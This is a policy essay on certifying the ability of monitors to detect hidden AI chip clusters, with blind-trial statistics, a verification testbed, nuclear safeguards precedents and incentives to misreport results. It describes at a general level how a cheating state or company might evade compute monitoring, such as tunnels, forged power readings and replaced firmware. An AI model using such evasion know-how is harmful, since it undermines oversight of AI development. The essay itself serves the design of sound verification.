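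Monitors who can find 100 chips may not be able to find 1,000. A thousand chips inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a great deal of power, might be harder to find than a hundred in a warehouse. ASTM's *E2862-23* (2023), a standard for people who inspect materials for flaws, similarly warns against assuming that inspectors who can find a small crack can also find a larger one.

The conditions of access matter because monitors who succeed with electricity records may fail without them. The assumed opponent matters too. A company can rent a building under a false name, but a government can also falsify the records, close its airspace and arrest whistleblowers.

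### Blind trials

To test the claim, a separate team would hide clusters for the monitors to find. The monitors shouldn't know where the clusters are, when they will appear or how many there will be. If they knew there were 29, they could keep searching until they had found 29, but in a real search they wouldn't know the number.

The team would also have to give both governments a sealed list of its sites beforehand. Otherwise, a government caught with a real hidden cluster could say that the cluster was part of the trial.

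Engineers already use this kind of test for cracks in spacecraft. NASA wants inspectors to demonstrate with 95% confidence that they can find at least 90% of cracks of a given size in critical metal parts, according to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021). One accepted method uses at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws.

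The number 29 comes from a short calculation. Inspectors who find exactly 90% of cracks will find 29 in a row with probability 0.9^29, or 4.7%. A perfect score would therefore be surprising unless their true rate was higher. For any detection rate, Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, give the smallest number of trials as

n = log(1 − confidence) / log(detection rate), rounded up

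One miss raises the requirement to 46 trials. The table applies the same method, at 95% confidence throughout, to hidden clusters of 100 H100s, using the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss | Cost of chips with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 18 | $34 million |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | $91 million |
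| 95% | 59 | 93 | $184 million |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | $934 million |

The last column assumes that all the clusters run at once. Reusing one cluster 29 times would cost only about $3 million, but at six months a trial it would take more than fourteen years. The team could save money by filling some buildings with electric heaters, which would look much like chips to a thermal camera or an electricity company. But trials with heaters wouldn't test whether monitors notice chips missing from sales records.

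Eleven successes would be enough in the earlier example, where monitors had to catch just over 75% of violations to deter cheating. Requiring a 99% detection rate would take far more tests and might add little deterrence.

Good monitors can fail these tests by chance. A team that finds 98% of clusters has only a 56% chance of finding 29 out of 29. With 46 trials and one miss allowed, its chance of passing rises to 77%, so monitors who trust their methods should ask for the longer test.

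Monitors who want the option of a retake have to ask for it before the test starts. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* describes an aerospace practice in which an inspector who misses one of 29 cracks may try 17 more, and passes by finding them all. Because this gives the inspector two ways to pass, someone with a true detection rate of exactly 90% would pass 7.2% of the time, so the real confidence is about 93%. Unlimited retakes are much worse. Monitors with a true rate of 90% who took the 29-cluster test ten times would have a 38% chance of passing at least once, and an agency that changed its software slightly between attempts could call each one a test of a new system. The certifier should therefore register every trial in advance and publish the failures.

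The trials also need buildings with no hidden chips, to measure false alarms. Koshti and colleagues point out that an inspector who calls every part flawed will find all the flaws. In their examples, they allow false alarms on at most 1% of sound parts. In a search of a million buildings, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 wasted visits. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, monitors would have to examine 2,995 ordinary buildings without a false alarm. This is probably the cheap part of the trial, because ordinary buildings are easy to find.

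### Hiding places that nobody would demonstrate

The 95% confidence accounts only for chance variation in the trial's results. Gilliam and colleagues' calculation assumes that the chance of detection stays the same throughout the trial, and that one result doesn't affect another. If the team hides all 29 clusters in rented warehouses, finding every one is weak evidence that monitors would find clusters in tunnels under a military base.

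A government that cheats also chooses where to hide its clusters. If monitors find 98% of the clusters hidden in warehouses but only 20% of those in tunnels, a government that knows this will use a tunnel, so the relevant rate is 20%, not the average. Certifying ten hiding tactics separately would take 290 successes instead of 29, and would still cover only the tactics that somebody had thought of and was willing to demonstrate.

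Governments have good reason not to demonstrate their best hiding methods. If China hid a test cluster using its most effective method and American monitors found it, the method would be ruined. If they missed it, the sealed list would still show them where it had been. The United States would have the same worry about its methods. Trials could be more realistic if each government gave the hiding team some of its powers, such as control of a utility or a closed site, but they would probably still overestimate how well monitors do against a state.

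Years of real searches that find no violation can't certify monitors, because monitors who are bad at finding clusters will also report that they found none. If a government puts the chance that a rival is hiding a cluster at 20%, and its monitors detect 90% of such clusters, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 2.4%. If they detect only 30%, the chance falls to about 15%. The government has to know the detection rate before it can learn much from an empty search.

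### Lucid Computing's testbed

Nobody seems to have run public blind trials of the search for hidden AI chips. The closest practice is testing monitoring equipment at a declared site. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute that runs its own clusters. Lucid builds the equipment, and the institute is in charge of attacking it.

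The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid doesn't see it beforehand. Before testing begins, they agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures. Amodo reports that the testbed is already operating.

The test starts with two servers holding sixteen H100s in total, and claims about where the chips are, how they are being used and which model they have loaded. A device starts up before the server, checks the server's components and signs its power readings. Other equipment monitors the network traffic without keeping a copy, and a separate computer compares all this evidence with the owner's list of jobs. Attackers will try to replace firmware, forge power readings, smuggle data out through the network and tamper with the hardware.

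Lucid's targets include detecting any unauthorised move of the chips and estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. At a bigger site with 10,000 H100s, a cheat who could exploit that whole margin could hide about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year. But Lucid would rely on several overlapping checks, so the cheat would also have to get past the others.

Separating the builders from the attackers and publishing failures are the parts most worth copying. But the published targets don't include a detection rate or a level of confidence, and Lucid will repair serious faults as the attackers find them. Repairs are the point of a testbed, but after a repair, earlier successes apply to a system that no longer exists. A certifier would have to freeze the design and start counting again. Lucid says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has worked out how to scale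 it to 100,000 chips, and that it can't check undeclared ones. In the terms used earlier, the testbed could help to measure e but not d.

### What nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear inspectors have worked to written detection goals for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its goals on a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Its glossary defines this as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms.

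The time allowed for detecting a loss depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and one to three months for plutonium in used fuel. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, says inspectors should therefore aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the plutonium is already separated, and within three months if it is still in used fuel.

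For AI, the equivalent of a significant quantity is the smallest dangerous cluster, and the equivalent of conversion time is the length of the forbidden run. Negotiators would find it harder to agree on these numbers than on the nuclear ones, because physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs and that amount doesn't shrink every year.

The IAEA's goals proved too strict for large reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel and extract its plutonium. Lyman's example is Rokkasho in Japan, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. One significant quantity of plutonium, eight kilograms, is about 0.1% of what would pass through the plant annually. Accounting errors at such plants were typically about 1%, so a shortfall of ten significant quantities could be an ordinary mistake.

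To be 95% sure of detecting a loss, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the loss has to be at least

E = 3.29 × σ × A

where σ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium processed between inventories. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT used this formula to estimate 246 kilograms for Rokkasho with yearly inventories, more than thirty significant quantities.

Since E grows with A, more frequent inventories help. With weekly inventories, E would fall to about 5 kilograms, and Miller found that inspectors could then detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity. But an inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the plant would hardly ever run. Engineers instead tried to estimate the plutonium inside equipment while it was running, with mixed success.

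The accounting condition for chips, N ≤ D/e, leads to the same problem. If D is 8 kilograms and e is 1%, a plant could safely process 800 kilograms between inventories. Rokkasho would process about ten times that in a year.

### Plants that operated anyway

Governments went ahead with reprocessing before the measurements improved. Japan had been reprocessing fuel at a plant in Tokai since 1977, and by 2005 it was testing a larger one at Rokkasho. For a time, the IAEA used a relaxed goal based on what instruments could detect at a given plant. It dropped that goal from its revised criteria in 1991, but the expected error at reprocessing plants was still 1% ten years later.

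In 2003, Japan admitted that the plutonium measured at Tokai over the plant's lifetime was 206 kilograms less than the estimated amount shipped there. It later attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste, radioactive decay and plutonium stuck in the metal casings of the fuel. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any of the plutonium, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

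An accident at the British plant Thorp came close to being a blind trial of its monitoring. A broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities, onto the floor of a sealed part of the plant. The leak was beside a tank used for accounting, and the plant's operator had advertised almost continuous tracking of its material. Staff noticed a discrepancy only after eight months. European inspectors, who by Lyman's account had a goal of detecting a loss within one month, don't seem to have noticed any sooner.

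Lyman is a critic of reprocessing, and his figures cover only material accounting. The IAEA also uses seals, cameras and inspections, so a thief would have to get the plutonium past those too. But he quotes designers of Rokkasho's safeguards as saying that the safeguards' success depended most on full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Success that depends on cooperation is a weak basis for certifying monitors against a government that intends to cheat.

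For AI, the danger is that governments set a strict detection goal, allow large data centres before anyone can meet it, and then weaken the goal to match what their instruments can detect. A ceiling tied to monitoring makes larger training runs wait until the goal is met, but it works only if the certifier can't lower the standard.

### The "broader conclusion" and the Iran deal

The IAEA also issues something like a certificate for a whole country. If a country has accepted full safeguards and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, the IAEA can reach the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. For 2024, it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries with both agreements in force. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

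The conclusion rests on the absence of "indications" of diversion or undeclared activity, and the IAEA says it can't provide absolute assurance. Lyman notes that even the agency's head of safeguards had conceded that the additional protocol wouldn't guarantee finding every secret site. Even so, once the IAEA has reached this conclusion about a country, inspectors can do less at some facilities there, and NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA definition that allows longer detection times.

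This finding is about a country's behaviour, but a ceiling tied to monitoring needs a finding about the monitors' ability. The two kinds of finding overlap where inspectors have poor access. The IAEA warns that older agreements with some countries significantly weaken its ability to reach a credible conclusion, partly because they suspend the duty to report all nuclear material. But no country's permission to build larger nuclear plants depends on inspectors passing a test.

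The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came closer to tying permissions to findings. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), earlier sanctions resolutions would end without another vote once the Council received an IAEA report confirming that Iran had taken agreed steps, such as limiting its uranium enrichment. The report arrived in January 2016, and most UN and EU sanctions ended that day.

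In the next stage of *Annex V*, the timetable Iran agreed with the E3/EU+3 (six major powers and the EU), further sanctions would end after eight years or when the IAEA reached the broader conclusion, whichever came first. The eight years ended first, and by then the United States had left the deal and Iran was breaching it. A set of UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme still expired in October 2023, as USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* records. The EU kept its own sanctions, and in September 2025 the UN and EU reimposed those they had lifted in 2016, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*.

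Negotiators had a reason to include the date, since it protects a country from a certifier that never finishes, and 61 countries were still waiting for the broader conclusion. But a training limit that rose after eight years or on certification, whichever came first, would rise even if monitoring hadn't improved. It would be safer to make the fixed date a deadline for holding the trials and raise the limit only if they are passed.

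### Who would certify, and by what vote

A treaty secretariat with permanent staff, like the IAEA's, could certify the gain. It could protect commercial secrets and compare results across countries. Its staff could also reach a finding without a vote by governments, as IAEA staff do when they draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. But the secretariat would depend on governments for access and intelligence, and the United States and China might not accept its judgment on something they consider vital to their security.

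Each rival could instead certify its own monitors. This fits the purpose of the trials, since China needs to know whether its own monitors can find American clusters. It also suits the design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which doesn't require chips that both sides trust. But each side could reject good evidence without explaining itself, or rely on spying that it refuses to discuss. And if American monitors can find clusters of 100 chips in China but Chinese monitors can find only clusters of 1,000 in America, the shared ceiling has to be based on the weaker result.

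A joint technical panel could run the trials and publish the numbers, and the governments would decide whether to accept them. Scientists from both sides would see the same misses, which should make it harder for either government to misrepresent the results. This seems the best of the three arrangements, though agreement among experts can be fragile. Soon after experts met in Geneva in 1958, new data undermined their estimates.

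The voting rule determines which mistakes are more likely. Under the Iran nuclear deal, ministers would meet at least every two years and decide by consensus (E3/EU+3 and Iran, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2015). Consensus makes a bad certificate less likely to pass, but it also lets one member block a good one. If two governments would each wrongly refuse a sound certificate 30% of the time, independently, it would pass by consensus 49% of the time. A majority vote avoids this deadlock when there are more than two members, but if the only voters are two rivals, a third party has to break the tie.

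The two governments could agree on the passing grade before the trials and let the result take effect automatically, as the IAEA's report did in 2016. Most of the bargaining would then take place before anyone knew who would benefit. Either government could still suspend a certificate for a limited time if it found evidence of a new way to hide chips, but the suspension would become permanent only if both agreed. A government could abuse this power, but only until the time limit ran out.

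Plan A has no such rules. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues explains in detail how governments would watch each other's chips and threaten to destroy them, but not how they would decide what to permit. When the scenario's American and Chinese presidents disagree over models that keep learning on the job, they bargain, threaten and yell until they reach a deal. The critic argues that agreements exist to narrow such contests, citing the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement as an example. The critic also doubts that the gap is an oversight, because any procedure that suited one country would tend not to suit the other, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

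The Plan A side replies that its team debated how much structure to impose and thinks it made the right choice. They invite better proposals and argue that even case-by-case bargaining, with open research and the threat of mutual destruction, would be better than the present situation. The critic answers that leaders won't put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would end. The critic adds that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing.

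The critic has the stronger argument, at least on whether governments would sign. Blind trials could provide a procedure for part of the problem, since two governments can agree in advance that 29 finds out of 29 is a pass. They wouldn't have settled the argument about models that learn on the job, because that argument was about whether the models were safe.

### Certificates that expire

A certificate should last only as long as its safety margin. If monitors can find clusters a third the size of the smallest dangerous one, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the margin is gone after one year. If monitors can only find clusters at least half the size of the smallest dangerous one, the margin lasts less than eight months. A tenfold margin lasts about two years. In general, a margin of m lasts log(m)/log(g) years when efficiency grows by a factor of g each year.

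Inspectors would be familiar with annual renewal. The IAEA reports its conclusions every year, and Koshti and colleagues describe calibration stickers, typically valid for a year, on the instruments used to look for cracks. A full trial every year might cost too much, but the certifier could repeat part of it annually and order a complete one after a new generation of chips appears or a new way to hide chips is discovered.

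Some events, above all the loss of access, should end a certificate immediately. Results from a trial with full access would be irrelevant in a country that had shut monitors out. Iran hasn't let the IAEA into its bombed nuclear sites since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA's director general has said that the agency can't provide assurance that Iran's programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps to resolve the outstanding questions.

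What happens if nobody acts is just as important. If governments failed to renew an expiring certificate, developers would lose permission for the larger runs and the lower ceiling would return. New START had the opposite default, and its limits ended when the treaty expired in February 2026, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes.

Hardware could enforce this. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips that perform computations above a certain size only with an unexpired licence. It expresses confidence that some version is feasible but says several technical problems remain. With such chips, governments wouldn't have to order every developer to stop, because the larger runs wouldn't start.

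A licence would have to outlast the run it covered, or let the developer save a partly trained model and wait. A three-month licence would leave some room for delays in a one-month run. But a developer who started a ten-month run shortly before the yearly trial would be relying on the monitors to pass it.

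## Who gains from overstating or understating monitoring

People who wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons had a reason to argue that monitoring didn't work, because better detection would have meant a stricter ban. If the limit on AI training rises with what monitors can check, people who want larger training runs have a reason to overstate what monitors can do, and people who oppose larger runs have a reason to understate it.

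AI companies would have the most money at stake. Before any agreement exists, a company that opposes limits may argue that nobody could enforce one. Once governments tie the limit to monitoring, the same company gains by arguing that the monitors are excellent. A government that wants larger models shares this interest, although it would partly be deceiving itself, since it relies on its own monitors to catch a rival. A government that plans to cheat has a stronger motive, because if the certifier overrates the rival's monitors, the cheating government gets a higher limit and a better chance of keeping its cluster hidden.

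Firms that build monitoring tools depend on grants and contracts, which tend to go to teams that report progress. The agencies that fund these firms have to justify their budgets, and an official who has spent five years on a detection programme won't want to report that it failed.

Opponents of AI development, by contrast, can gain from understating how well monitoring works. If poor monitoring is the only thing keeping the training limit low, people who think larger models are dangerous have to criticize the monitoring, even when their real objection is to the models. A separate safety limit would let them make that objection openly. They also have a reason to overstate how well outsiders can verify a complete halt, because that makes a halt look more practical.

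A country that is ahead under the current ceiling may want the ceiling to stay where it is. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract China to Plan A, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. His argument is about the bargain rather than test results, but a government that disliked the bargain could dispute the results instead of admitting that it wanted to stay ahead.

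Intelligence services have their own reason to understate what they can detect. Suppose a service can find clusters as small as 100 chips because it has an informant at a chip distributor. Proving this could expose the informant, so the service may let everyone believe that it can find only clusters of 1,000 chips or more. It might even prefer this, because a rival who was misled could build a cluster of 500 chips and get caught.

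### What people have done so far

Nearly all of this section is prediction, because no AI agreement has ever let anyone win a larger training run by exaggerating what monitors can check. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the two leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither government has explained how this will work. Neither report mentions a limit on training.

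The public claims about monitoring have mostly been modest. The AI company employees who asked for pacing tools in July said the tools weren't available yet, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked with the White House about building them. Amodo says it believes verification is possible, but describes its own system as a pilot. *Introducing Plan A* says the plan's monitoring technology should take one or two years, and discloses that its author has recommended grants to organisations working on that technology.

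This candour is welcome, but it is easy for now, because someone who wants funding to build a tool has good reason to admit that the tool doesn't exist. The temptation to exaggerate would come later, when a good result could raise the limit on training.

### When overstating pays

Let B be what someone gains from a higher ceiling, q the chance that others expose the exaggeration, and F the penalty if they do. Overstating pays when

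B > q × F

The condition for secret training differed slightly because it assumed that a violator who was caught lost the gain. Here, a developer can finish a one-month run long before anyone discovers that the certificate was wrong, and it will still have the model.

If a company expects to earn $2 billion from a larger run and sees a 10% chance of exposure, only a penalty above $20 billion would deter it. A small toolmaker couldn't pay anything like that. If it is worth $20 million and a favourable result would bring it a $50 million contract, overstating pays even when exposure is certain, unless its managers could also go to prison. Governments are harder still to punish, since no court can fine the United States or China for exaggerating. The other side could leave the agreement, but it may want the larger runs too. (All these sums are invented.)

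The same condition applies to understating, with B as the gain from keeping the ceiling low, but q is probably much smaller. Monitors who claim to find every cluster of 100 chips will be embarrassed if someone discovers one they missed, whereas a search that finds nothing can't disprove a claim that they might miss one. American pessimism about telling Soviet nuclear tests from earthquakes may have been an honest mistake, but it outlasted the test-ban negotiations of 1963, and a deliberate underestimate could last just as long.

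Tying the limit on AI training to monitoring gives people much more to gain from overstating or understating what monitors can detect. Under a fixed limit, a study showing that monitors can find clusters of 100 chips instead of 1,000 mostly affects how inspectors plan their work. If the limit depends on monitoring, the same study could allow every leading company to train with ten times as much computation.

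A pass mark also concentrates that value on borderline results. Monitors with a true detection rate of 95% would miss exactly one of 29 test clusters about a third of the time. If the test allows no misses, the whole increase depends on whether that one counts. Companies could argue that the hiding team falsified more records than the rules allowed, and opponents could argue that a real cheat would have falsified even more. Scientists would dispute this anyway, but usually without billions of dollars at stake.

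### The radiation detectors that needed a certificate

The United States has made a large reward depend on certified progress in detection before. Radiation detectors at American ports and border crossings couldn't identify the source of the radiation, so harmless cargo such as ceramic tiles set them off. Vendors said a new generation would cut false alarms by 80%, according to Physics Today's *DHS changes tack on radiation detection* (2011). In October 2006, Congress barred the Department of Homeland Security from buying the new detectors at full scale until its secretary certified "a significant increase in operational effectiveness". Certification would release up to $1.2 billion.

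The office developing the detectors also ran the tests. In *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, Aloise and Rhodes (2007) testified for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. They found that the detector office had rehearsed with almost all the materials it later used in the formal tests, and had let the contractors adjust their machines to recognise them. Experts from the Energy Department and the national laboratories asked for harder tests that used more of the materials that can mask a dangerous source. The office refused because it couldn't get the materials before the certification deadline. It also tested the existing handheld devices without a standard procedure that customs officers rely on, which may have made the new detectors look better by comparison.

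The office strongly disputed the criticism. The Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program* reports that an independent review found no bias in the results, though it called parts of the testing "not ideal" and noted that nobody had independently tested the detectors in operation. The case is therefore better evidence that a deadline and a large purchase can weaken a test than it is of deliberate deception.

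The next round of tests, in 2008, was more rigorous. The plan barred contractors from running the tests, customs officers took part, and a different branch of the department was to lead the final phase. But Congress had not defined a "significant increase", so the department wrote its own criteria. In a later *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* testimony, Aloise (2009) objected that the criteria required only a marginal improvement in detecting certain materials that could be used in a weapon.

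The choice of test conditions also affected the results. The new detectors did better than the old ones when the shielding around the material was about as thick as official guidance assumed, but the advantage shrank with slightly more or less shielding. Energy Department and laboratory officials told GAO that the guidance reflected what the old detectors could sense rather than what smugglers could do. A certifier could make the same mistake by testing monitors only on clusters of exactly 100 chips, in buildings chosen to suit the available sensors.

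The detectors then failed field tests in 2009 and 2010. According to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013), kitty litter and granite set off too many false alarms, and the machines sometimes wouldn't turn on or couldn't run for a full day. The department cancelled the programme in October 2011 without approving full-scale production.

The certification requirement worked insofar as a weak test never led to the full purchase. But it had a lot of help from GAO, the National Academies and the customs service, which could all examine the programme and did not stand to profit from the sale. A panel of American and Chinese officials would probably face less outside scrutiny, especially if much of the evidence was secret. Aloise warns that closely linking tests to decisions about buying equipment encourages agencies to postpone difficult tests and limits open discussion of the results. A monitoring-linked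 ceiling deliberately creates a similar link between tests and decisions.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paid verifiers comes from factories in Gujarat, India. High-polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid an average of about $480, so auditors probably often skipped measurements.

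In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system over two years in a study of 473 plants. They randomly chose about half the plants to use the new system, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

At the chosen plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

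Under the usual system, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. For airborne dust, auditors put only 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks put 59% above it. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they wouldn't attract attention:

| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
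| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants under the new one, so a better choice of auditors can't explain the whole difference.

The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities when a reading was more than ten times the limit, and rarely did so when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants changed their behaviour in response to honest reports mainly where they expected the regulator to act on them.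 Gujarat later adopted part of the reform, and since 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that two years may have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the engineers who checked them.

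For AI, the results apply best to audits of the chips that companies declare, because a second team can examine the same logs, just as the engineers could return to the same chimney, and a national regulator can punish a false report. The reform did nothing about plants that filed no audit, roughly three in ten each year. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them. An AI regulator would have the same trouble with owners who never declared their chips.

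Rival governments are a much harder case. The Gujarat regulator had power over both the plants and the auditors, but nobody has such power over the United States and China. A government could also offer an auditor far more for a good report than the few hundred dollars a textile plant could, or threaten the auditor's family. Auditors in Gujarat had little reason to exaggerate pollution, so the experiment did not test verifiers who want to make monitoring look worse than it is.

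### Remedies and the incentives they leave

An agreement could start by keeping the people who build monitoring tools away from the tests, as the American department did in its 2008 detector tests. Builders then can't tune their equipment to the exact clusters in the trial. But this doesn't solve the problem when one agency hires both the builders and the testers and needs the project to succeed. A testing company that depends on repeat business may also learn which results its customers like.

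Random assignment prevents companies from shopping for a lenient tester. Suppose three of ten qualified laboratories are lenient. A company that can choose will pick one of them every time, but a random draw gives it only a 30% chance. If two randomly chosen laboratories both have to approve the result, the chance that both are lenient falls below 7%. This works only if there are enough laboratories. If all ten rely on the same agency for funding, or all hope that monitoring will succeed, choosing among them at random won't remove the bias. Central payment would help with the funding problem if the money came from a fund that the agency didn't control.

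Publishing failures stops agencies from reporting only their successes. The radiation-detector programme needed such a rule. In testimony, Aloise criticised one of its test reports for not disclosing that some comparisons rested on too few runs. But publishing failures also helps cheats. If monitors miss every cluster in a tunnel, cheats who read the report will know to hide theirs in tunnels. To limit this, both governments could receive the full results while the public learned only the number of trials and how many the monitors failed. Intelligence services would still keep their best methods out of the trials, and domestic opponents of the kind Daley describes could use the failures to demand ever stricter checks.

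Rival states could test each other's monitors, with Chinese teams hiding clusters for American monitors to find and vice versa. A rival has less reason than a friendly contractor to make the test easy. Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun joint study of the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification between the two countries, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

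This arrangement is weak if both governments want larger training runs, because each can hide its clusters badly so that the other's monitors pass the test, leaving everyone else to bear the risk. A government that wants to preserve its lead can make its test too hard to pass. Observers from other countries could make both tricks more difficult by approving the hiding plans beforehand.

Raising the ceiling in small steps reduces the reward for each false certificate. Ten increases of about 26% add up to a tenfold rise, so a company that exaggerates once gains 26% instead of 900%. The company also has more to lose if being caught cancels the remaining steps. But it still has an incentive to exaggerate slightly at every step. If each certificate overstated the improvement by 10%, and each built on the one before, ten of them would overstate the total by a factor of 2.6. Measuring the detection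 floor from scratch every time would keep the errors from compounding, but would require ten full trials. Opponents would also get ten chances to object.

Finally, the agreement could restore the old ceiling automatically after a failed test. This would raise the penalty for exaggeration, because a company that built data centres for larger runs might be unable to use them as planned. Officials also wouldn't have to vote for an unpopular reversal. But restoring the ceiling can't erase the models that companies have already trained, and it would give companies a stronger reason to seek a favourable result in the next test, since they would need one to protect what they had built. A government that wanted a lower ceiling could try to make the test fail, so the agreement should allow a quick second trial by a different team before the reversal becomes permanent.

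Most of these remedies catch overstatement better than understatement. Planted clusters can show that monitors are worse than they claim, but an intelligence service that wants to look weak can deliberately miss them. If larger models are the main danger, understatement is the safer error, since it only delays training that might have been acceptable. It is less safe for a government that needs legal projects to stay ahead of a hidden project.

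### When officials explain the evidence away

Even when tests are honest, the decisions based on them may not be. In July 2026, a critic of Plan A pointed out that officials have to interpret the evidence from all its monitoring equipment. For example, they must decide whether missing chips are a bookkeeping error or the first sign of a secret project. In many of the failures the plan imagines, the critic wrote, the monitoring works but the people in charge find reasons to dismiss what it shows. Regulators defer to companies, or officials approve a risky project because they want it to succeed.

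The critic accepted that threatening to destroy a cheat's data centres could remove the incentive to cheat deliberately. But the threat can't stop someone from reading ambiguous evidence in the most convenient way. The American accusations about Soviet nuclear tests suggest that officials can err in the other direction, by treating an uncertain measurement as a likely violation.

The proposed remedy was a set of personal commitments, including telling the truth when it hurts one's own interests and repairing the harm one causes. These seem too weak, because an official who explains away a warning usually believes the explanation, and a promise to be truthful wouldn't change that.

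Dismissing warnings can look like good judgment. If auditors report 100 discrepancies a year and 99 are bookkeeping errors, an official who ignores them all will be right 99 times. Most of the plutonium that seemed to be missing from Japan's Tokai plant turned out to have an innocent explanation. After years of such explanations, an official could easily dismiss a discrepancy that mattered.

A fixed rule would leave less room for this. The two governments could agree that inspectors visit any site with more than 500 chips unaccounted for, whatever the owner's explanation. A cheat would try to keep every discrepancy just below 500, much as auditors in Gujarat reported pollution just below the limit. Inspectors should therefore also visit a random selection of sites with smaller discrepancies, and add up the missing chips across all the sites each government controls.
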